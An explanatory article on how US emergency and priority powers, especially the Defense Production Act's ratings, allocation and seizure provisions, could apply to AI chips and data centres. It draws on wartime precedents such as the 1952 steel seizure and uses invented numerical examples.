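# Emergency and priority powers over computing resources

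## The kinds of power a government can use over computing

Emergency and priority powers let a government direct private businesses in a war, a disaster or a serious shortage. Officials can use them to move the government's order to the front of a factory's queue, decide which customers receive a scarce product, or take over or shut a plant. Legislatures wrote most of these powers with steel, fuel, ships and food in mind. The powers came to cover computing more recently, once AI developers began to need it in quantities that few companies can supply. This capacity is usually called compute, and it includes specialised chips, the data centres that hold them, and time on them.

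The law that comes up most often is the US Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for a much wider range of purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) mentions missile production and deliveries of baby formula. Other American laws cover communications networks, electricity and foreign transactions, and European countries and China have their own laws. The wording of these laws varies greatly, but they can do only about five things to the owner of a computing site.

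### The parts of a cluster

An AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Developers produce the weights in a training run, a computation that can last months. Training uses accelerators, which are chips for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs). A cluster links many accelerators through a network fast enough for them to work on one job.

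The following example and its prices are invented. A cluster has 100,000 accelerators on one site. A property company owns the land and the building. A cloud company owns the chips and employs the engineers who keep them running. An AI developer has rented 80,000 of the accelerators for three years and is using all of them for one training run. The cloud company rents the other 20,000 by the hour to hospitals, universities and start-ups. If each accelerator, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the site needs 150 megawatts from the local utility, about as much as 120,000 average American homes.

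| Part of the cluster | Who usually controls it | What an order to that party could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and servers | A cloud company, or a developer that buys its own | Move capacity between users, or switch it off |
| Network, storage and scheduling software | The operator's engineers | Decide which job runs on which chips |
| Building and cooling | The cloud company or a specialist landlord | Close the site |
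| Electricity | The utility and the grid operator; sometimes generators on site | Cut the power, or protect it |
| Training code, data and weights | The AI developer | Halt the run, change it, or hand over the model |

Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their capacity from larger companies. These arrangements matter because an order to the wrong party achieves little. The landlord in the example can do even less than the cloud company, which can cut off the training run but has no right to the weights and may not know what the job is computing.

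These powers matter mainly because computing capacity is scarce and spending more does not quickly fix the shortage. If capacity were plentiful, a government could rent what it needed. A handful of companies make the most advanced accelerators and the memory that goes into them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of the leading chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Customers also commit to capacity long before it exists, so a cluster may be fully booked when it opens.

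Electricity is the other constraint. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy projects. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, reported that new data centres will need plans either to pay for the extra demand they create or to build their own supply. Officials said the law could lead to $1.5 trillion of energy investment. That projection comes from people promoting the law, but it gives some idea of how much building they think the country lacks. Trump also predicted that the United States would have almost half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term. Even if he is right, the rest will be in countries where an American order has no direct force.

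### Five things an order can do to the owner

A priority power lets a government require a company to fill its order ahead of other work. The United States does this through rated orders, which are contracts with a government priority rating. If the defence ministry orders 10,000 accelerators for ninety days, the cloud company must accept the order and fill it first, but it keeps its property and is paid about $43 million at $2 per accelerator per hour. If it fills the order from the hourly pool, the hospitals and start-ups lose half their capacity and the training run is unaffected. An order for 40,000 would exhaust the pool and take a quarter of the developer's chips in the middle of a run.

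Allocation lets the government decide who may use computing capacity, for what, and on what terms, even if it is not a customer. It can do this to every cluster in the country at once. American rules provide for three forms. A set-aside requires a firm to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received, and a directive requires a firm to take or refrain from certain actions, according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of something that may be used for a specific purpose, according to a parallel Transportation Department rule on the website CustomsMobile. In the example, a set-aside might hold 15,000 accelerators back from the hourly market. An allotment might cap any single training run at 40,000, which would halve the developer's job, and a directive could then send the other 40,000 to vaccine research.

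Requisition is the compulsory taking of a computing cluster, or of its use for a time, normally in return for compensation. The cloud company stops being a supplier and can instead claim payment. Requisition is in theory the most drastic of the powers, but it may be the least convenient for a computing site, because the state would still need people who know how to run the site, and most of them work for the company it has displaced. Owning the chips would also not give the state ownership of the model on them, which belongs to the developer.

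Under a prohibition, officials order the developer to end its run, forbid any run above a certain number of FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation), or close the site. The government gains no computing from this. Shutting the whole cluster would cost the cloud company $4.8 million a day in rent at the same $2 price. In the United States, at least, owners generally find it harder to win compensation for a ban than for a seizure, because the government has acquired nothing. A ban is also easier to carry out, because nobody has to understand the network to turn it off, and the utility could cut the power from outside the site.

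A government can also compel a cluster's owner to report who rents the accelerators, how many of them work on one job, how much computation the job has used, or what tests of the finished model found. This is the mildest of the powers, and it leaves the cluster running as before. Some of this information is hard to learn any other way. If each of the developer's 80,000 accelerators performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training run reaches about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. An official with only a power meter could tell that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training one very large model or a hundred small ones. The other powers depend on this one, because an official who does not know which company has 80,000 accelerators on one job cannot order that company to stop.

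An order's legal category does not always match these effects. The eCFR's examples of a directive include orders to stop or reduce production, to prohibit the use of selected facilities, and to divert a facility from one purpose to another. An American official could therefore try to halt a training run with an order that the regulations class as allocation. Whether a court would find that a statute about production authorizes an order to stop producing is a separate, major question.

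### What the Defense Production Act contains

The DPA began with seven titles, of which three survive:

- Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of goods that national defence needs.
- Title VII holds the definitions, the power to obtain information from businesses, the rules for voluntary agreements among competitors, and the clause that ends the Act.

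The Act lets the government set priorities, allocate resources and compel information. It also once let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power, Title II, to expire in 1953, along with the titles on price and wage ceilings, labour disputes and consumer credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act has no title on prohibition, so the wording of a directive matters a great deal.

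Congress amended the Act in 1991 to let the president allocate services as well as "materials and facilities", according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, which reproduces the central section of Title I. The change made the Act fit computing better, because most users of a cluster buy time on it rather than chips, and that looks much more like a service than a material.

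### Triggers

Statutes of this kind exist because ordinary buying breaks down in a crisis. A supplier that has already sold its output would owe its customers damages if it served the government instead, and a bidding war raises the price for everyone. New legislation may take months, and the executive usually cannot commandeer private business without legal authority. Legislatures therefore grant broad powers in advance and attach a trigger, an event or official act that must occur before the powers can be used.

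These powers have three common triggers. Some need a war or the threat of one, as the strongest American powers over communications networks do. Others need a declared emergency. For example, the president must declare one before using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 to block transactions with a foreign connection. The DPA's priority power needs only a modest official finding. The president may give priority to any contract that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", even when there is no war or declared emergency.

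Title I sets a stricter test for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition of using Title I at all, but the statute's text requires them only for control of the civilian market. On that reading, the defence ministry's order for 10,000 accelerators would not need them, but a national cap on the size of training runs probably would. The cap's status is arguable because the test mentions only "material", and rented computing time may not be one.

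In practice, a finding can come quickly. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020, and five days later an executive order recorded his finding that protective equipment and ventilators met the stricter test. In June 2026, a presidential memo on munitions was based on fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The memo opened the way to voluntary agreements among arms makers but did not compel anyone.

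Critics think the Defense Production Act has become too easy to invoke. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents now use a wartime tool to intervene in the economy generally, under a definition of national defence that keeps growing. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would tighten Title I by requiring a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The change might restrain presidents less than it appears to, because they often declare national emergencies and renew many of them every year. A president who wanted priority on an AI cluster could probably declare another.

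### End dates

Broad powers are also limited in time. Sometimes the limit applies to the emergency or to an individual order. IEEPA is permanent, for example, but the emergency declaration it depends on lapses after a year under the National Emergencies Act unless the president renews it. In other cases the statute itself is temporary, and most of the DPA expires unless Congress votes to extend it.

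Congress nearly always renews the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and at least two lapses in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The end date is still more than a formality, since the requisition power ended in 1953 because Congress declined to renew it. Renewal also gives members a regular chance to bargain over changes such as those in H.R. 7688. An extension of five or six years saves legislative work, while one of a few months gives members time to argue about amendments.

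Some provisions of the Act remain in force when it lapses, including the liability shield for firms that comply with it and the section on voluntary agreements. A 1975 law also preserves a separate power over domestic energy supplies. After making the required findings, a president could still use that power to steer scarce equipment towards building power stations, some of which might supply data centres.

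A stopgap spending bill moved the DPA's end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). At the end of November the White House was suggesting another stopgap to 31 March, but CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers had not agreed on a plan. The December deadline still stood on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

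The 2025 lapse suggests what would happen if a deadline were missed. The law firm Haynes Boone advised in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones, but could arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already carried a rating. In the example of the invented cluster, a contract that the defence ministry had rated on 10 December would still bind the cloud company after a lapse, but a new one on 12 December would have no priority over the start-ups.

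## Wartime control of industry and the steel seizure of 1952

Congress gave the president powers over both priorities and allocation in 1950, because priorities alone had failed during the Second World War. American officials relied on priority ratings when they began rearming for that war, since ratings were easy to issue. Within about two years the ratings had lost much of their force, and officials had to allocate the country's metal directly.

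### How priority ratings lost their value

From 1940, military buyers rated their contracts, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated contracts first. President Roosevelt set up the War Production Board, which replaced two earlier bodies, on 16 January 1942, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. By then a great many contracts carried the top rating, A-1. In the summer of 1942 officials added AA ratings above it, with AAA for emergencies, and buyers started competing for those.

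In a hypothetical country, mills make 100,000 tons of steel a month and four buyers want a total of 140,000 tons. If the orders have equal standing, the mills cut each one by the same proportion.

| Buyer (thousand tons a month) | Wants | Gets if only the army has a rating | Gets if all four have the same rating | Gets under allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 50 | 50 | 36 | 45 |
| Navy | 40 | 22 | 29 | 30 |
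| Merchant shipyards | 30 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Builders of new factories | 20 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Total | 140 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The army starts as the only buyer with a rating and gets all its steel. The navy may need ships just as badly, so it asks for the same rating, and the shipyards and factory builders follow. Once all four have it, the mills hold 140,000 tons of top-rated orders but can make only 100,000. The rating still puts these buyers ahead of a bathtub maker, but it no longer helps a mill choose between a tank and a destroyer. The army now gets 36,000 tons instead of 50,000, so it asks for a new, higher rating, and the others soon want that one too.

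Buyers also have a reason to exaggerate their orders. If buyers expect to receive 71 per cent of what they order, the army can order 70,000 tons in the hope of getting 50,000. If all four buyers do this, orders reach 196,000 tons and each buyer gets exactly what it got before. Officials, however, can no longer tell from the order book how much steel the country needs.

Priority ratings work while rated orders take up a small part of output, but they fail when officials can issue ratings for more than the mills can make.

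### The Controlled Materials Plan

The War Production Board first asked each manufacturer to apply for its own materials under the Production Requirements Plan. *Time* reported in late 1942 that the scheme had become bogged down in its own red tape. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board six weeks earlier, replaced it with the Controlled Materials Plan. *Time* described his plan as "vertical" because the metal went to the agency running a weapons programme and then down the chain of contractors.

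The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium in listed shapes, and let officials add other materials. Each agency used bills of materials, which listed what went into each tank, ship or engine, to work out how much metal its programme needed. The Board then cut the requests so that their total did not exceed the output it expected for the quarter. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their subcontractors. Mills had to fill orders that carried an allotment before any others.

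In the example, the navy's 30,000 tons would not cover every ship it wanted, so its own officers would have to decide which ships to postpone. Under ratings, the steel mills had in effect made that decision.

The Controlled Materials Plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). It had fourteen claimant agencies, including the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission, the office that supplied America's allies, and an Office of Civilian Supply. Civilians needed an agency because war industry depended on them. A wartime administrative history on the online archive ibiblio describes the aim as diverting resources from all civilian uses except those that kept the economy able to support the front.

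American munitions output had already risen steeply during 1942, before the plan began, so the plan may deserve less credit for the country's enormous output than historians long gave it. It probably did more to stop programmes from obstructing one another than to raise total production. The Truman administration found it useful enough to bring back in 1951 for the Korean War.

The plan depended on a fairly small number of mills making the metal, and on engineers being able to count how much of it went into a ship. Accelerators also come from a fairly small number of producers, but developers cannot say as confidently how much compute a model of a given quality will need. An agency that wanted more than its share could therefore easily pad its request.

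### Seizures of plants and railways

Allocation left factories with their owners, but presidents seized some when an owner or a strike stood in the way. Justice Felix Frankfurter listed the seizures in an appendix to his opinion in the 1952 steel case, published in the report of the U.S. Supreme Court. The list has 11 entries for the First World War period. For the Second World War period, it has 59 seizures over labour disputes, up to the end of 1946, and 8 for other reasons. An entry may cover one factory or a whole industry. One from October 1945 covers half of the country's oil refining capacity.

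In the First World War the government often took over companies' property because it wanted the buildings. The War Department took a carpet company's premises in Lowell, Massachusetts, for a cartridge manufacturer, and a tea company's premises in Hoboken, New Jersey, for another. It took the Liberty Ordnance Company's plant after the firm failed to deliver field guns, and put the American Can Company in charge. It also took plants from two other firms because they had not filled compulsory orders.

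The government's largest seizure of the First World War was of the railways, which it held from 28 December 1917 to 1 March 1920. Congestion and labour trouble had slowed the movement of war goods. While in control, the government raised wages and changed how the lines operated. It also took over telegraph and telephone lines in 1918. President Roosevelt seized the railways again for about three weeks from late December 1943, and President Truman seized them for nine days in May 1946.

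Most of the later seizures were meant to keep people at work. Some succeeded at once. When workers at Cleveland's electricity company struck on 12 January 1945, the government seized the company the next day, the strike ended, and the owners had it back on 15 January. Others did not, as when coal miners struck twice in June 1943 while the government held the mines. In about ten cases the list shows no strike. The owner had typically refused terms that the War Labor Board, the government's wartime arbitrator, had recommended, and officials imposed them during the seizure.

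In seizures over labour disputes, the existing managers usually stayed. One of Roosevelt's orders told the Secretary of War to let them carry on "to the maximum degree possible". When the managers were the problem, officials had to replace them. The aircraft maker Brewster, which was behind on its deliveries, got a new board within about a month in 1942. The Navy's appointees ran a bearings factory and a safe company until the end of the war or close to it, and another shipbuilder, Todd, ran a Los Angeles shipyard. These replacements also had experience in industry.

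The most famous seizure was of the retailer Montgomery Ward. Its chief executive, Sewell Avery, refused a new union contract despite orders from the War Labor Board, and in April 1944 Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the company's Chicago facilities. Soldiers carried Avery out of his office, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. In one poll 60 per cent of Americans disapproved. The government left after about two weeks, but in December it seized facilities in Detroit and other cities and kept them until October 1945.

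Avery argued that the seizure was illegal because his company sold consumer goods and produced nothing for the war. The legal basis for the April seizure was unclear. The museum attributes it to the Smith–Connally Act of 1943, which covered plants, mines and facilities equipped for manufacturing, production or mining, but Frankfurter lists no statute for it. A federal appeals court ruled for the government, and the company got its property back before the Supreme Court could hear the case. The owner of a data centre could make an argument similar to Avery's, because a data centre sells the use of its machines and ships no goods.

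### What the government paid

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. For goods with a market, the government owes the market price at the time and place of the taking, as the U.S. Supreme Court held for coal in *United States v. New River Collieries Co.* (1923). For a business it holds only temporarily, it usually owes the value of the use, which is roughly a fair rent. At the hypothetical price used earlier of $2 per accelerator per hour, using 100,000 accelerators for ninety days would come to $432 million.

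Compensation is harder to settle when the seized business loses money. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), a mine operator claimed $36,128.96 for its losses while the government held its mine from May to October 1943. The government argued it owed nothing. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, officials had made the mine's managers act as government agents, flown the American flag at every seized mine and put up signs reading "United States Property!". All nine justices agreed that this was a taking. In an earlier case, the Court had treated seized mines as if the government held full title to them.

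The justices split over who should bear the loss. Justice Hugo Black and three others thought that a government which runs a business is entitled to its profits and must absorb its losses, unless the owner has agreed otherwise. Four dissenters would have awarded the company nothing, because it had shown no rental value and no loss caused by the government. Justice Stanley Reed cast the deciding vote, reasoning that the government owed only the extra losses its own decisions had caused. The company therefore kept $2,241.26, about 6 per cent of its claim, mainly for a wage increase the War Labor Board had recommended.

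Reed's approach could matter a good deal for AI developers, many of which spend more than they earn. A developer that was losing money before a seizure could not expect the government to cover those losses merely because it had taken control. The developer would have to show what losses the seizure itself had caused, and the value of finishing a model three months before a competitor is very hard to prove.

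The government may owe owners nothing when it orders them to close but does not take over their property. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to stop work so that their equipment and miners could go to more urgent uses. The owners sued, but in 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* that there had been no taking and the government owed them nothing. The Court noted that the government had never occupied or used the mines. The case is the closest wartime precedent for an order to switch off accelerators and leave them in place.

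### Truman and the steel mills

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their union could not agree on a new contract. Mediation failed, and so did an inquiry by the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that dealt with pay disputes. The union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, but Congress took no action.

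The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge blocked the seizure on 30 April, an appeals court suspended his order the same day, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May. On 2 June it ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. This was quick for a constitutional case, but the government had held the mills for almost eight weeks, more than half the length of a ninety-day training run.

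Black, writing for the Court, rejected the government's argument that the companies did not need an injunction because they could claim compensation later. He reasoned that the damage would be hard or impossible to measure, and that earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. An owner who thinks a seizure has no legal basis therefore has a strong reason to go to court at once.

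Black held that the president's power to seize property had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government relied on the president's general executive power and his role as commander in chief, not on any statute. Black answered that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was a job for "the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He wrote that Congress could have authorised the seizure but had not.

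Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and his separate opinion has had more influence on later cases. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress had done:

- When Congress has authorised an action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges it faces a heavy burden.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president relies on his own authority in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
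- When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress had no power to stop him.

Jackson put the steel seizure in his weakest category of presidential power because Congress had already written rules for this kind of problem. If the government needed steel for itself, the Selective Service Act let it place compulsory orders and seize a plant that refused them. Title II of the DPA let it acquire property against the owner's wishes. If a strike threatened the whole economy, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 provided for an inquiry and a court order that could send workers back for eighty days. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that Congress had passed that law over Truman's veto and that many people saw it as hostile to labour.

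Truman used none of them. The government's lawyers called the Title II procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. That argument hurt their case because it implied that the president could ignore Congress's conditions whenever they were inconvenient. Frankfurter added that in 1947 the House had rejected, by more than three to one, a proposal to let presidents seize industries in disputes like this one.

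Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority had overlooked the emergency. He argued that Congress had ordered a vast rearmament programme that needed steel, and that Truman had kept the mills open while Congress decided what to do. This was a serious argument, and Congress did have time to object. But the majority gave less weight to Congress's silence in April 1952 than to its earlier refusal to grant the power to seize industry.

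Unlike the steel seizure, the government's seizure of the railways rested on a statute. When the Court heard the steel case, the government had formally held many railways since August 1950 under a 1916 law that let the president take over transport in wartime. It returned them on 23 May 1952, while the justices were still considering their decision.

The same reasoning applies to computing. Congress has passed several laws that let a president direct suppliers, so a president who took over a cluster because those laws were too slow would repeat Truman's mistake. A president who placed a rated order under the DPA would be in a much stronger legal position, and any lawsuit would be about what the Act means.

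### Which seizure powers survive

The requisition power that Truman found too slow lapsed in 1953, but its conditions are still useful to compare with those of the older powers that remain in force. In the table, the details of Title II and the basic terms of the naval power come from Frankfurter's appendix.

| Power | When a president can use it | Main limits | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title II, 1950 to 1953 | National defence needed the property at once, and other reasonable means had failed | From 1951, mostly movable property; land and buildings required a court process | Just compensation, with 75 per cent at once if the owner disputed the sum |
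| Selective Service Act, section 18 (50 U.S.C. 3816) | National security calls for prompt delivery of goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces | The company must first refuse or fail to fill an order; orders above $25 million require notice to Congress and a 60-day wait | Fair rent |
| Title 10, section 4882 | War, or when war is imminent | The company must first refuse an order; the plant must be able to make arms or necessary military supplies | Fair rent |
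| Naval procurement (50 U.S.C. 82) | War | The president can take over any factory, even if its owner has refused nothing; a separate power covers makers of ships or war material that refuse or fail to fill an order | Just compensation, with half at once if the owner disputes the sum |

Section 18 is the easiest to trigger because it requires neither war nor a declared emergency. The president only has to make a finding after consulting the National Security Resources Board, which ceased to exist in 1953 and whose functions have since passed to other officials. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, an executive who wilfully disobeys an order risks three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

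The wait for larger orders is a real obstacle. An order for 10,000 accelerators for ninety days, at about $43 million, would have to go to the armed services committees of both houses and then wait sixty days. Those days run only while Congress is in session, so the wait can be much longer. The law also allows either house to block the order during that time. The Supreme Court struck down single-house vetoes in 1983, so that provision probably has no force, though the waiting period may well survive. An official could avoid the wait by renting the same 10,000 accelerators for 52 days, which would keep the order below the limit.

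A larger doubt concerns what the government can order under Section 18, which covers "articles or materials". Accelerators fit that description, so the law could apply to companies that make them. Rented computing time fits much less well, and Congress did not add services to this law as it did to the DPA in 1991. Section 18 also lets the Secretary of Defense make steel producers reserve part of their output for military orders, but Congress has written no such rule for chips.

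The Title 10 power has no spending limit or waiting period, but under the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* it applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". The section does not define imminent war or require Congress to agree that one is coming. The naval power also depends on war, but it is broader. According to Frankfurter's appendix, the president can take over any factory for use or operation during war, whether or not its owner has an agreement with the government. A separate clause, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Procurement of ships and material during war*, covers owners who refuse the Navy's orders for ships or war material. It lets the president take part of a factory and leave the rest with its owner. That part might be one hall of a data centre, if a court agreed that a data centre is a factory.

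Under section 18 and Title 10, a company that fills the government's orders keeps its plant, but the naval power does not guarantee this in wartime. Section 18 and Title 10 allow the government to seize a plant to produce something, but not to shut it down.

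## How a US priority rating works, and what one for AI chips would do

Any lawsuit over a rated order for accelerators would depend largely on one sentence in Title I of the DPA. As currently codified, it lets the president require that contracts he considers necessary for national defence "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". To secure that priority, he may require any company he finds "capable" of the work to accept such a contract. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary.

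Priority ratings do not cover contracts of employment. The government could put a rating on a cloud company's contract to supply computing time, but it could not use a rating to make the company's engineers work.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls priority the Act's "workhorse", which agencies use regularly, including for software and IT services. He groups compelled acceptance with allocation and says both powers go much further. But the statute ties compelled acceptance more closely to priority, since it lets the government compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority". Companies accept rated orders every day, and serious arguments begin only when the government wants something they do not already sell.

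Congress narrowed these powers in 1953, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. It kept them for defence production but generally ended them for the civilian market, except in special cases of shortage. That is why controlling the civilian market requires the stricter findings of scarcity and hardship.

### Who can issue a rating

President Obama divided the Title I powers among departments in Executive Order 13603 of March 2012. The Commerce Department received industrial resources, a broad category that covers most goods and services no other department controls. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the exceptions:

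- Agriculture has food, and the domestic distribution of farm equipment and fertiliser.
- Energy has all forms of energy.
- Health and Human Services has health resources.
- Transportation has civil transport.
- Defense, through the Army Corps of Engineers, has water.

Commerce runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) for the resources under its jurisdiction. Accelerators clearly fall under it, and rented computing time probably does too. But Commerce cannot apply DPAS to communications services covered by a separate executive order from July 2012. Those services could include the long-distance links between data centres. An official who wanted a working cluster and the electricity to run it might therefore need help from at least one other department.

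Commerce lets other agencies, above all the Defense Department, rate their own orders, but each order must support an approved programme. The Secretary of Defense approves military programmes, the Secretary of Energy approves energy ones, and the Secretary of Homeland Security approves most of the rest. If a civilian agency wanted 20,000 accelerators to test dangerous AI models, Homeland Security would probably have to approve that purpose first. It could well do so, because Congress has widened the meaning of national defence to include natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

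Rated orders are common. The Defense Department estimated around 2020 that it places some 300,000 a year. Homeland Security placed a little over 1,000 in 2018, many of them for disaster relief. A guide for members of NDIA, a defence trade association, credits the system with speeding up deliveries of body armour and mine-resistant vehicles. NDIA is sympathetic to the system, but the number of orders suggests that most suppliers fill them without resisting. Chip companies that sell to defence contractors have very likely filled many. A rated order for 20,000 accelerators would be unusual for its size and for the number of people it made wait.

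### What a company must do with a rated order

There are two levels of rating, DO and DX. A DO order goes ahead of any unrated order, and a DX order goes ahead of both. The Defense Department keeps DX for a short list of programmes, such as nuclear submarines and missiles. A rating also includes a code for the programme, which doesn't affect the order's priority. An order for military electronics might carry the rating DO-A7.

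The order must state a delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), be signed by someone authorized to place it, and state that the supplier must follow the DPAS rules. An order missing any of these elements has no special force, however senior the official who sent it.

The supplier has fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. An emergency preparedness order can set a shorter limit, as little as six hours if the hazard has already occurred or twelve if it is imminent. For example, if a cyberattack had knocked out hospital networks, an agency could in principle order capacity from a cloud company and require an answer within six hours.

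A supplier cannot refuse a rated order because it is busy with unrated work, and it cannot charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. If it cannot deliver by the requested date, or if a new DO order would delay rated orders it has already accepted, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. A DX order can displace accepted DO orders but not accepted DX orders.

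Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a supplier may also refuse a rated order if the buyer is unwilling to meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, wants something the supplier does not provide, or is a contractor that makes the item itself. The last ground does not apply to orders from the government.

A company may refuse a rated order for something it makes or acquires only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. An AI developer that owns its cluster and has never rented any of it out could rely on this exception. If it had rented out a tenth of the cluster, it would have to accept rated orders up to about that tenth. By default, then, companies that rent out computing are more exposed to rated orders than a developer that uses all its machines itself.

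A supplier with a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extension of priority ratings* gives the example of a company that has a DO-A3 order for a navigation system and must use the same rating to buy the semiconductors for it. The chip company must then do the same with its suppliers, and so on down the chain. A company doesn't have to use the rating on orders below $125,000, or a somewhat higher figure tied to federal purchasing rules, if the goods will arrive on time without it.

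A company may not use a rating to buy more than it needs or to get it sooner than necessary, and it needs specific authority to use one to buy production equipment. A chip packager with a rated order could move its existing machines onto that order, but it could not use the rating to buy new ones without that authority. These limits help prevent the padded orders that weakened the wartime ratings.

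A buyer or supplier who has trouble with a rated order can ask Commerce for special priorities assistance. Officials can look for another supplier, resolve a conflict between two rated orders, or let a company use a rating it would not otherwise have. They can also issue a directive, which takes precedence even over a DX order to the extent they specify. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs DPAS, explained its assistance process more clearly in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

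Wilfully disobeying the DPA can bring a fine of $10,000 and a year in prison, and general federal sentencing law can raise the fine. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which would worry a large chip company more. A company that faces unusual hardship can ask Commerce for an exception, but it normally has to comply while it waits.

### A rated order for 20,000 accelerators

In another invented example, an American vendor ships 100,000 accelerators a quarter, or about 1,100 a day, and has sold all of next quarter's output to four groups of customers. None of their orders is rated. The Defense Department then places a DO order for 20,000, for delivery by the end of that quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, the order costs $600 million, which the department must pay from funds Congress has already provided, because a rating provides no funding.

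The vendor must accept the order and must reschedule other customers, but only as far as needed to meet the delivery date. If it has 20,000 spare accelerators in a warehouse, no other customer is affected. If it has none, it must divert units, including finished ones ready to ship to other customers. The rules do not specify whose units to take, so the vendor could cut every customer by the same share or protect the customers it most wants to keep.

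| Customer (accelerators in the quarter) | Booked | If the vendor cuts everyone equally | If it protects its two largest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud company | 50,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| AI developer | 25,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Second cloud company | 15,000 | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| Universities, hospitals and start-ups | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Defense Department | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
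| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The vendor has commercial reasons to choose something like the last column. The burden of a priority rating meant to help the armed forces could then fall mostly on buyers with little bargaining power, even though no official decided that it should.

The effects also last beyond the quarter. If the next quarter is fully booked as well, the 20,000 displaced units join the queue, and each later customer waits about eighteen days longer. The backlog clears only when the vendor increases output or customers cancel orders. The vendor would also need at least eighteen days to fill the order from new output, even if it shipped nothing to anyone else. If the department asked for delivery in ten days, the vendor would have to reject that date and offer a later one.

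Suppose the Energy Department then places its own DO order for 90,000 accelerators in the same quarter. The vendor has only 80,000 left and cannot take units from the Defense Department's earlier order, so it would have to offer Energy a later date. Energy could ask Commerce for a directive, or the government could give one of the programmes a DX rating. Officials faced the same problem with steel in 1942, and with a single vendor, two large orders are enough to cause it.

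The rating could also speed up production in the parts of the supply chain inside the United States. The vendor would have to pass the rating to its American suppliers of circuit boards, power equipment or cables, for example, and they would move the vendor's orders forward.

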